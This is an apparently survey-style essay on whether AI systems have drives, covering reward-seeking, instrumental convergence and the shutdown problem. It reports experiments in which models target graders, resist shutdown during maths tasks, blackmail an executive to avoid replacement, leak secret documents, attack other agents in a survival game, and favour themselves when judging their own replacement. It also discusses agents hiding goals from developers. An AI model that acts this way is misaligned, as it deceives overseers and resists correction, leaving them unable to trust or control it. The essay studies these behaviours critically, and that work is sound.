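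A language model may learn to target the grader, even though the coin agent did not learn to target the coin, because the model trains on a wider range of tasks. The coin agent played one game, in which running right worked every time. A language model may train on thousands of tasks, from algebra to poetry, and hardly any shortcut works in all of them except finding out what the grader rewards. In the OpenAI and Apollo study, one late version of the model was asked for a random odd number but answered 4, after receiving apparently stray data indicating that a grader would reward even numbers.

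### An aim, an urge or a split character?

Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The difference could matter a great deal after release, when nobody is grading the model. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that similar motives are at least as plausible as reward-seeking and carry different risks.

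Jan Betley (2026) doubts that a single motive explains the behaviour. *RL creates split personas* argues that rewarding a hack teaches a model both that hacking is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in similar situations. Other training tasks cancel much of the general lesson but leave part of the specific one. The model could end up with one character for difficult coding tasks and another for conversation, possibly with different beliefs. For example, the model might correctly say, when asked directly, that it is connected to the real internet, but during a task that rewards breaking into a system, it might conclude that everything around it is a simulation.

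This would explain why the model that Qi and colleagues trained behaved well in most tests. It would also mean that more training in good character might not help as long as other tasks reward cheating. Betley offers no new experiments and concedes that his account doesn't explain why models mention the grader more as training continues. He suggests that "the grader would want this" may have become an excuse for whatever the model was going to do anyway, and puts the probability of this at about 30 per cent. One reader objects that reasoning about the grader also raises scores when no misbehaviour is involved, so it can't be only an excuse.

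Others think that even "character" makes the behaviour sound too purposeful. In the discussion *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant complains that Claude Opus makes its work look more successful than it is. The model readily agrees that its user dislikes this, then does it again. A model trying to please the user, or even to fool a careless judge, should stop once it learns that the trick has failed, so the participant calls the behaviour "an overpowering urge", using "urge" in its everyday sense rather than Bach's.

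An urge like this resembles a drive in that, on this account, the model makes its work look good whether or not anyone is impressed, just as a sterile mouse still eats. Unlike hunger, though, the urge doesn't come from a deficit and has no obvious point of satiation. The o3 experiment favours the other view, since the model's behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader. The two disputes concern different models, and a single model could have both a flexible aim and some habits that no longer serve that aim.

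### Drexler's case against standing drives

Drexler argues that people expect AI systems to have drives because every intelligence they have met came from evolution. Evolution selected whole organisms, so it shaped every ability an animal has to serve survival and reproduction. AI developers select parameters, network designs and training methods by task performance, and they do not score a system on its own persistence.

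Drexler thinks training produces responsive agency by default, which means the system applies intelligence to a task when someone supplies one. It can reason about goals and act on them without having any of its own between tasks. Even a program trained by reinforcement to win a game has not learned to want to play often, or to play at all. Drexler adds that there may be no lasting individual for a drive to protect, because developers increasingly combine many models that run briefly and then stop. He proposes organising powerful systems in the same way, with some models drafting plans, others criticising them and people making the decisions.

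He allows that imitation, reinforcement learning, deliberate design or commercial pressure could each give AI systems something like drives. He calls this contingent agency, because it depends on choices that developers could make differently. He also does not think responsive systems are safe, because he worries that developers will select them for pleasing people and that this will harm human judgement.

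The hacking experiments fit the central part of his argument surprisingly well. The Anthropic model pursued high scores ruthlessly during a task, but the researchers found no lasting project beyond it. The experiments also show that an agent with no standing drives can still do serious damage before its task ends. And if ordinary commercial training supplies the conditions for contingent agency, his claim about what happens by default is less reassuring, because only one part of the training has to reward a bad motive.

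Boudry, who agrees with Drexler, thinks the word "goal" has misled people. He says an animal's goals are drives that belong to a coherent self and can't be put aside, while a program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context. He compares a deceptive chatbot to one that declares its undying love, since he thinks the deception and the love are both only apparent. He writes that a language model will sit idle for ever if nobody asks it anything. That is true of a chatbot, but an agent can now work for many hours on a single request, and one of his readers expects that agents will soon have fairly coherent goals over long periods.

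### Wanting as a useful description

The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, replied to a similar criticism from Séb Krier of Google. In a passage that Boudry quotes, the group defends talk of AI motives as "useful and predictive". Interpretationism, a more ambitious philosophical version of this idea, holds that having a desire is behaving in ways best explained by attributing that desire. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*. On this view, a system without hunger or feelings could still want something.

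Shah and colleagues take a similar approach for practical purposes. They attribute a goal to a model when its behaviour amounts to performing some task well, without requiring any inner representation or desire. Langosco and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation by comparing how probable an agent's path through a grid would be if it were heading for some square with how probable it would be if the agent were following rules with no goal. They calculated a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed for an agent that reliably went to the wrong square, and 0.0674 for one that got stuck when it started from a new position.

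The same behaviour often fits several goals. Until the researchers made the wall permeable, "move right" and "go to the wall" explained the coin agent's behaviour equally well, so choosing between them would have been a guess. Attributing a desire to a language model is more useful when it predicts behaviour in a situation where rival explanations predict something else, as the o3 study tried to do.

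Developers already use motives to classify failures. Anthropic (2026) tested models from six companies in simulations and distinguished harmful compliance, where a model carries out a harmful request, from cases where it pursues its own motives. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. A model may be aware of a grader without trying to please it, just as a student can know her essay will be marked and still write what she thinks.

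Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked for preferences more directly in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, covering everything from money to human lives, and fitted a utility to each outcome. In the statistical model they used, each utility is a bell curve, and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

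where μ is the centre of a curve, σ its spread and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If x is centred on 1, y on 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. If its choices went in circles, no set of utilities would fit them well. The fit was better for more capable models, whose preferences were more often complete and transitive. Some of these preferences were ones that no developer would have asked for, such as valuing lives in some countries above lives in others.

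This is evidence of structure in the answers, but the method makes a model choose even when it has no preference, so an observer may mistake a forced choice for a real ranking. Small changes of format can also alter what models say they value, as Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found with survey questions in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). Averaging over different wordings removes some of this noise, but it doesn't show that the average governs anything the model does. A stronger test would be to give a model a long task in which it could quietly favour the outcomes it had ranked highly, and check whether it does.

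## Would any capable agent protect its own existence?

Evolution gave animals a fear of death because it usually helped them leave descendants. AI systems have no such history, but an agent without that fear may still have a reason to avoid being switched off. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell on this: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot fetching coffee can tell that someone further down the corridor is about to switch it off. It is more likely to deliver the coffee if it takes another corridor.

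For this robot, survival is an instrumental goal. Once it has delivered the coffee, it has no reason to resist being switched off. An agent with survival as a terminal goal would try to stay on even with nothing left to do. Either one might avoid the person in the corridor, so we can't tell from shutdown resistance alone which kind of goal is behind it.

### From any goal to survival

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown unless its designers took precautions. By "drives" he meant tendencies that AI systems will have unless something counteracts them, so his drives need not involve a deficit or satiation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more general version of the argument in 2012. It goes roughly like this:

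1. The agent has a goal that lies at least partly in the future.
2. If the agent is still running then, it can do things that make success more likely.
3. Shutdown would therefore make success less likely.
4. The agent can foresee this, and it chooses actions by their effect on its goal.
5. So, other things being equal, it has a reason to avoid shutdown.

The conclusion does not depend on what the goal is, so agents with quite different goals would all have a reason to stay on. This is an example of instrumental convergence. Bostrom applied similar reasoning to gathering resources, becoming more intelligent and keeping one's present goals. An agent has a reason to keep its present goal because it will stop working towards that goal if the goal changes.

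Intelligence alone isn't enough to make an agent protect its existence, though. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, is very good at its games, but as Thornley points out, it has no information that people could shut it down and no way to stop them. An agent whose goal is only to give a good answer now gains little from running longer. And a robot sent to fetch coffee loses nothing by stopping if a second robot is ready to fetch it.

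### Goals that count against survival

An agent may not pursue everything that would help it reach a goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, observes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The same may be true of the coffee robot. If it values delivering the coffee at 10 and doing what people ask at 30, it should stop when someone asks it to.

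The companion paper *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) applies this to survival. Even if survival helps with one of an agent's goals, it may not help with the whole set. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing its other goals and how much weight each has.

Thornley worries that developers may fail to give agents the right goals and weights. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of always doing what people want without being willing to cause a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him. The comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because breeders spent thousands of years selecting dogs that don't attack their owners.

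Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI agents would pursue power until they had permanently disempowered humanity. He is right that Bostrom's five steps are far from enough to establish this. But a robot can take another corridor without wanting to disempower anyone, so his objection does little to rule out a modest tendency towards self-preservation. He also discusses Dmitri Gallow's finding that very intelligent agents may tend to prefer choices that keep their options open. Gallow doubts that this would lead them to disempower people, since doing so could reduce their options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Other philosophers, including Nathaniel Sharadin, have also criticised instrumental convergence.

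### Counting the outcomes beyond shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to turn the informal argument into a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They asked what behaviour would be best for most reward functions. Alex Turner later argued that trained agents need not aim at reward.

Suppose an agent comes to a fork where one path ends in shutdown. The second path leads to a beach, a library and a garden, and the agent can choose one and stay there for good. If we draw a value for each of the four outcomes independently from the same range, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best outcome is on the second path three times in four. If the second path led to 99 places, the best outcome would be there 99 times in 100.

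The theorem doesn't need random draws. We can see this with any four different values, say 9 for shutdown, 5 for the beach, 3 for the library and 1 for the garden. An agent with these values chooses shutdown, but if we swap the 9 with any of the other values, the agent keeps going. There are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and the agent keeps going in 18 of them.

This version of the theorem assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so only where it ends up matters. An agent that cared only about the next step would compare shutdown with the first place on the other path, and each would be better half the time.

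Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it as the average reward an agent could get across many reward functions. If each outcome's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, shutdown scores 1/2. A lasting choice between two outcomes scores 2/3, because the agent can take the better one. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads immediately to "game over", while other moves leave thousands of possible endings. For most reward functions, the best policy avoids immediate death, even though most of these functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

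In the theorem, shutdown is one outcome among many. The theorem also implies that most reward functions would not make a robot stay forever at one particular spot in the middle of a room. Unlike that spot, shutdown is a state the agent can't leave.

Thorstad uses this feature against the argument. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of 97 connected states that the agent can never leave, where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. With the beach, the library and the garden, that makes 100 outcomes, and the best is in Dreamland 97 times in 100. If counting outcomes predicts behaviour, most agents will enter Dreamland, and designers have an easy way to make them safe. But a sensible agent would probably notice that the dreams are much alike and value them about as much as shutdown, in which case counting outcomes is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

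A defender could answer that outcomes count only when the agent's goals distinguish between them, and that most goals distinguish between the outcomes available if the agent stays on but not between those in Dreamland. That seems right, but the argument then depends on assumptions about the agent's goals, which the theorem was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Training does not pick goals at random

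Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others, since designers try to specify good ones. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) addressed part of this problem by modelling trained agents. In their model, an agent learns a reward function that leads to the best behaviour in every situation it met during training. They assume it is equally likely to learn any such function, so situations it never met could have any reward. When the agent reaches a new situation from which it can reach many others, the reward function it has learned will probably favour one of them over shutdown.

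Thorstad objects that learning doesn't work like this. Someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time can steal it, kill it, scare children with it or walk away. A person who has learned not to steal will almost certainly walk away, and adding more ways to misbehave hardly changes that. Likewise, an AI system that has learned what theft is can apply the lesson to a new kind of snake.

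The coin experiment fits neither view completely. The agent learned an unintended goal, but running to the right was a simple habit, nothing like a random choice from all possible goals.

Thorstad also relies on language models' understanding of morality. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligence trying to cure cancer quickly, it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o said it would not and gave good reasons. Its answer is weak evidence about what a model would do, because AI agents sometimes cheat while referring to the instructions that forbid it.

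Training could also make self-preservation more likely than a random draw would. Language models may learn it by imitating people, as Drexler warns. Thorstad's objection removes one reason to expect self-preservation in nearly every capable agent, but some kinds of training could still produce it.

### A button and three choices

Thornley's theorems make no assumption about how an agent got its goals. They concern an agent that faces a shutdown button and can leave it alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Suppose someone will press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if the agent tries to prevent this and 0.9 if it tries to cause it. The average values are then:

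| | Leave alone | Prevent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on is worth 10 and shutdown 4 | 7 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| Staying on is worth 4 and shutdown 10 | 7 | 4.6 | 9.4 |

The theorem covers agents without numerical utilities too. If an agent prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, it will try to prevent the pressing. If it prefers what happens after the pressing, it will try to cause it. Thorstad lists six assumptions behind this result:

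- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what other options are available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better result.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between results that it is indifferent between.
- It plans backwards, predicting what it would choose at the next step and using that to choose now.
- It doesn't care about interfering with the button as such, only about what follows.

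Thornley adds two more theorems. One suggests that an agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the button is pressed. Patience also makes an agent more useful, but the other theorem shows that a patient agent will accept a loss now to influence the button later. In the first row of the table, preventing the button from being pressed is worth 2.4 more than leaving it alone. An agent that has to act one step in advance would give up as much as 2.16 to stay on if it values the next step at nine tenths of this one. A less patient agent that values the next step at half of this one would give up at most 1.2.

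Thorstad thinks this leaves out what happens when someone asks an agent to stop. His dog prefers to eat something it has found in the street, but drops it when he asks. A request can change an AI agent's preference by giving it information. Suppose an agent expects its plan to do 10 units of good but sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm. The plan is worth about 9 units on average. If an urgent request to stop raises the agent's estimate of that chance to 1 in 20, the plan is worth −40.5 units, and the agent should want to stop. This is consistent with all six assumptions. An agent that cares about people's wishes might also violate the last assumption, because it would object to tampering with the button after someone had asked it to shut down.

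Both replies work only if the agent cares about the disaster or the request. An agent that only wanted paperclips might learn from the request that people expected a disaster, and carry on. Thorstad accepts this but thinks anyone who expects agents to be so indifferent to people has to argue for it.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game, in which an AI system helps a person. The goal is agents that never try to block a shutdown the person wants. As the title indicates, the approach involves incomplete preferences and "non-Archimedean" utilities, which can express strict priorities.

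### When death counts as zero

Even an agent that plans perfectly may prefer to die. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies an idealised agent that knows how its environment works and maximises its future reward. The paper defines death as the point after which the agent observes nothing and does nothing. A dead agent receives no more reward, so death has a value of zero. The paper proves that the agent seeks death if rewards are always negative. If rewards are never negative, it avoids certain death as long as some other action has a value above zero.

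Suppose an agent would receive rewards of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5 in the three steps it has left. Living is worth 1.4 (ignoring discounting) and death is worth 0, so the agent avoids death. If its designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the rewards become −0.8, −0.3 and −0.5. Living is now worth −1.6 and death is still worth 0, so the agent prefers to die.

Subtracting the same amount from every reward usually doesn't change which plan is best, because every plan loses equally. But an agent that is shut down early avoids the later deductions, so the subtraction can favor shutdown. A designer could cause this by accident. If a robot loses a little reward at every step, to make it hurry, and its task turns out to be nearly impossible, shutdown may be its best option.

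A universal desire to survive therefore doesn't follow from intelligence or planning. This is compatible with Turner's theorem, which is about how often another outcome has a higher value than shutdown when shutdown can have any value. Martin and colleagues instead fix the value of death at zero, so whether their agent prefers to survive depends on whether life is worth more or less than zero.

They also studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that has to learn about its environment. Because AIXI never observes its own death, it grows more confident that its behaviour is safe, even when it isn't. Suppose an agent initially thinks its world is equally likely to be safe or to carry a 10 per cent chance of death at each step. After surviving ten steps, it will put the probability of the dangerous world at about 26 per cent, and after fifty steps at about 0.5 per cent. It may still expect to die from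 something it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff. Animals can't learn from their own deaths either, which would help explain why selection gave them inborn fears. An artificial agent without such fears might take too little care of itself, even if it had good reason to keep existing.

No computer could run AIXI exactly, and Martin and colleagues warn that real agents may behave differently. Their theory applies even less directly to language models, because these models do not necessarily plan to collect reward.

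### When a means becomes an end

An agent that protected itself only to serve its goals could still come to value survival for its own sake. This may happen partly because of how training systems learn what people want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, give the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. An assistant might conclude that she likes their taste, when she dislikes it and wants to be healthy.

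They describe a learned reward function r̂ as mixing up means and ends when, apart from changes of scale and starting point, it equals

(1 − β) × r + β × V

Here r is the reward that expresses the person's real goal, V measures how much good a state leads to later, and β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of confusion. A state that is useful only as a means has a high V and a low r, so any β above 0 gives it credit it shouldn't have.

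This can go badly wrong in an environment with only three states. The agent usually waits in a neutral state with a reward of 0. From there it can move to a means, which has a reward of −1, and then to the end, which has a reward of 20 and returns it to the neutral state. Suppose it takes 100 steps on average to leave the neutral state. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function mistakenly gives the means a reward of 1. Under this function, repeating the cycle would earn about 0.21 per step, but staying at the means would earn 1. The agent therefore stays there and never reaches the end. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small β has this effect if the end is valuable enough and takes long enough to reach again.

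A common method of learning rewards makes the mistake likely. People compare short clips of behaviour, judging both what happens in each clip and what it will lead to, but the method assumes that they judge only what happens in the clip.

This method could turn staying operational from a means into an end. Suppose people prefer clips in which a delivery robot recharges before its battery runs out, because a robot with a flat battery can't deliver anything. If the learned reward function rewards the robot for being charged, the robot may stay at the charger and neglect its deliveries. Extending the result to survival in this way would need testing, but the example resembles the case of the agent that kept collecting useless keys. If shutdown always reduces an agent's reward during training, avoiding shutdown could become a similar habit.

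### Agents that don't mind stopping

Martin and colleagues suggest making an agent suicidal, so that it destroys itself once it becomes capable enough to be dangerous. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk. For example, it might behave badly until someone shut it down, which is why Thornley wants agents that neither prevent nor cause the pressing of the shutdown button.

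His own approach is to train agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers ten coins to five in games of the same length, but has no preference between a short game and a long one. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would choose the longer game as soon as someone added a single coin to it. An agent that lacks a preference can still lack one after the coin is added, like the judge who could not rank justice against mercy.

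Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Thorstad describes, trained agents of this kind to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents learned to choose almost at random between the possible lengths and to collect nearly as many coins as each length allowed. The researchers measured this randomness by

−Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the probability of each length. With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, and one that chooses the longer game nine times in ten scores 0.47.

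Thorstad argues that this neutrality makes an agent give up a lot of reward. If the short game offers one coin and the long game ten, an agent that chooses at random collects 5.5 on average, while an ordinary agent collects 10. The loss grows without limit as the long game becomes more valuable. The researchers know that their measure of usefulness doesn't capture this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best result for the length it got. But the loss arises when the agent can influence how long it runs. Developers may prefer to decide that themselves, and they can still let a useful agent run longer.

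Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, proposes agents to which their own continuation doesn't matter in itself. If two states of the world differ only in whether the agent is running, then

U(running) − U(not running) = G(running) − G(not running)

where U is the agent's utility and G measures how far it has achieved its terminal goal. If running would achieve 3 more units of the goal, the agent should value running at exactly 3. This gives a precise definition of having no terminal goal of survival, but it doesn't solve the shutdown problem. Those 3 units are also a reason to avoid shutdown. The coffee robot that took another corridor would satisfy the equation.

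Mao therefore adds a constraint that stops the agent from considering its own existence when it plans how to reach its goal. This would block the reasoning that Omohundro and Bostrom describe, but it might also prevent the agent from planning to recharge or from finishing a job before scheduled maintenance. Mao also hopes to encourage indifference by training models on texts that express acceptance of an ending, but recognises that a model could learn to write calmly about its own shutdown and still prefer to stay on.

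### Would it accept a successor?

Mao's equation suggests a way to distinguish the two kinds of self-preservation. Researchers can change how an agent's survival affects its goal and see whether its behaviour changes too.

| Situation | Survival is only a means | Survival is also an end |
|---|---|---|
| A successor will serve the goal equally well | The agent has no reason to object | It objects |
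| The agent has achieved its goal for good | It has no reason to stay on | It tries to stay on |
| Shutdown would help the goal | It accepts shutdown | It resists, unless the goal matters more |
| It can keep running but never affect the goal again | It doesn't care either way | It wants to keep running |

The agent has to believe that the successor will be as good, or it may object to being replaced because it expects the goal to suffer. Researchers can learn more from the test by varying how good the successor is. Suppose an agent would complete 100 deliveries and refuses to be replaced by any successor that would complete fewer than 120. If it judges both figures correctly, it values its own survival at 20 deliveries.

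To check whether an agent's judgement is biased, researchers can reverse its role. Mao describes a benchmark by Migliarini and colleagues (2026) in which a model decides whether to replace an existing system with a new one. In one version the model is the existing system, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. The model is favouring itself if it exaggerates the drawbacks of switching when it would be replaced but dismisses the same drawbacks when it would be the replacement.

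Refusing a successor still wouldn't prove that an agent valued survival for its own sake. The agent may refuse because it wants to be the one to deliver the coffee, or because it wants reward that it can receive only while running. The last row of the table helps distinguish the second motive from valuing survival, because an agent that wanted only reward would gain nothing from continuing to run without it.

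An agent might also give the answer testers want to see. Thorstad notes that agents with goals their developers would dislike may have reason to hide them, citing Christian Tarsney's 2025 paper on deception, among others. An agent that wanted to survive could agree to be replaced by an imaginary successor if it expected developers to retrain it for refusing. So its behavior when it believes the replacement is real would be better evidence.

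## Do current AI systems show a survival drive?

In several experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to switch them off. Researchers call any behaviour that prevents or delays an AI system's shutdown "shutdown resistance", whatever its cause. An agent that wanted to survive would behave this way, but so might a model that was trying to finish its task, had misunderstood its instructions, or was playing a role in what it thought was a story.

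### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

The best-known experiment is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models maths problems to solve one at a time. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

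When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when they told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, but fell to 2 per cent when they said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He also points out that resisting harmed nobody in this experiment, and that the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came mostly from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4. Grok 4's behavior still counts against the view that simply asking a model to comply is enough to prevent resistance.

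Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda investigated the cause in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar test and ran it mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version of the test. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting anything except immediate shutdown as a failure, even if the model only tried to save its answers first.

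| What the researchers told the model | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the model itself will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has finished the maths | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. (A perfect score in 1,000 runs does not mean that a model would never resist. If it resisted in 0.3 per cent of runs, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no resistance at all.)

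In some of the earlier failures, the model stopped acting altogether because it mistook this for the way to accept the shutdown, so the clarified instructions also explained how to accept it. In the other failures after an advance warning, the model wrote that it needed to complete its main task or avoid losing its progress. In 89 per cent of the failures after a warning, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge.

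The last row of the table bears most directly on survival. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would have a reason to stay on after finishing its work, but these models showed no sign of wanting to. They may have had a weak preference for staying on that a clear instruction overrode, or they may have realised that nothing was at stake. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that a mild preference is possible. Palisade's clearer instructions had reduced resistance without eliminating it, and when the DeepMind team tried that wording, it worked less well than the team's own. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that behaviour this sensitive to wording is evidence against a strong survival drive, and that the test is too noisy to detect a weak one.

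### Threatened with replacement

Aengus Lynch and colleagues used a much more dramatic scenario in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They put 16 models in charge of email at a fictional company. Each model could learn from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. It could then accept the replacement or blackmail him.

In one version, the model had instructions to promote American interests, and its successor would have opposing goals. In another, the model had no such instructions, and the emails described the successor as having the same priorities but better performance. These are the percentages of runs in which some of the models attempted blackmail, out of 100 runs each:

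| Model | Successor with opposing goals | Successor with the same goals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 seems to have blackmailed to protect its goal, since it stopped when its successor would serve the company equally well. Claude Opus 4 usually objected even then, which looks like evidence that it valued survival as more than a means to a goal.

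However, some models wrote that they could not verify the claim about shared priorities. Others reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. A few went straight to statements such as "Self-preservation is critical". Lynch and colleagues suspect that a desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning and distrust of the set-up all played a part, but say it is unclear how much each contributed.

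Another experiment tested a conflict of goals without any threat to the model. The emails guaranteed that the company would not replace or restrict the model, and leaking secret documents to a rival firm would not increase its influence. All 16 models leaked them at least sometimes, at rates from 4 to 100 per cent. With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model attempted blackmail, and only one run produced a leak. A model can therefore act against its employer to pursue an assigned goal, without any survival motive.

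The researchers had repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave, and they deliberately closed off honest ways out. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi reports a test by Wyatt Walls suggesting that the self-preservation depended on one line in the model's instructions, about its ability to continue pursuing its goals. If so, the version without an assigned goal still contained a strong hint about what to protect. Walls adds that this is still worrying, because many real users will also write careless instructions.

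Role-play is another possible explanation. Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test before acting. It attempted blackmail in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent where it wrote that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model was knowingly performing for its testers. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so the runs may have differed in other ways, and a model playing a role might also write that the story was real.

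Directly instructing Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent. Clearer instructions helped much more in DeepMind's maths test, but the instruction to Claude prohibited a particular tactic and did not tell the model to accept replacement.

### A simulated struggle for food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models in a situation closer to an animal's. Their agents lived on a grid, used energy at every step and died when it ran out. They could gather food, share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The instructions described these rules but gave the agents no goal.

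In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Standing still used one unit per step, so an agent that killed the other could extend its survival by at most about 20 steps. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials.

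The researchers then added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 50 per cent to zero, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not change. Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's rate may have fallen because its aggression came from a genuine survival instinct, which a game did not arouse. Since one sentence about the genre had such a large effect, it seems at least as plausible that the model was continuing whatever kind of story it thought it was in, rather than acting on a survival instinct. The instructions encouraged storytelling by telling agents what would kill them and asking for their "thoughts and feelings".

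All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per model and condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and one of six with it. If the sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

Another test made agents choose between survival and a task. The researchers told them to fetch treasure within 20 steps and warned that they would have to cross poison, which would soon kill them. Four models, including GPT-4o, complied in only a third of trials, though three of the four had always complied when there was a safe route. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time despite the poison.

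This is weaker evidence of a survival instinct than it appears, because an agent must also stay alive to collect the treasure. The models that always entered the poison advanced only about half as far as agents with a safe route, so they may have died on the way. If so, avoiding the poison could have been a sensible response to an impossible task. To separate a survival instinct from the goal of getting the treasure, researchers could let an agent that enters the poison live just long enough to complete the task. Refusing would then save the agent's life but guarantee that it didn't get the treasure.

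Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to survival reasoning in the human text that models learn from, an explanation much like Drexler's mimicry channel. This is plausible, but all the models learned from such text and behaved very differently from one another, so later training must also matter.

### Judging its own replacement

Researchers can also ask models whether they mind being shut down. Perez and colleagues did this with questionnaires in 2023, according to Davaripour (2026) in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*. Models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. But training can just as easily teach a model to deny having such a preference.

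In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent decisions instead, using the role-swapping benchmark that Mao describes. They showed 23 models the test scores of an existing AI system and a possible replacement that scored up to five percentage points higher on average. Each model judged every case both as the existing system and as the replacement.

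If the replacement is one point better, a model that keeps the existing system in both roles may reasonably think the gain is too small to justify switching. But if it keeps the existing system only when it plays that system, its role must have influenced the decision. The self-preservation rate is the percentage of cases in which this happens. It ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a version of Grok 4 Fast, and exceeded 40 per cent in 13 of the 23 models. When playing the existing system, biased models often invented drawbacks to switching that they dismissed in the other role.

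The models also judged the cases as outsiders. In the most biased models, the outsider's decisions were generally closer to the replacement's than to the existing system's, which suggests that resistance to being replaced caused most of the bias. But the bias was strongest when the gain was small, and in those cases one model, gpt-oss-20b, mostly favoured the existing system when judging as an outsider. So some of the inconsistency there may have come from the would-be replacement overselling itself, which isn't self-preservation.

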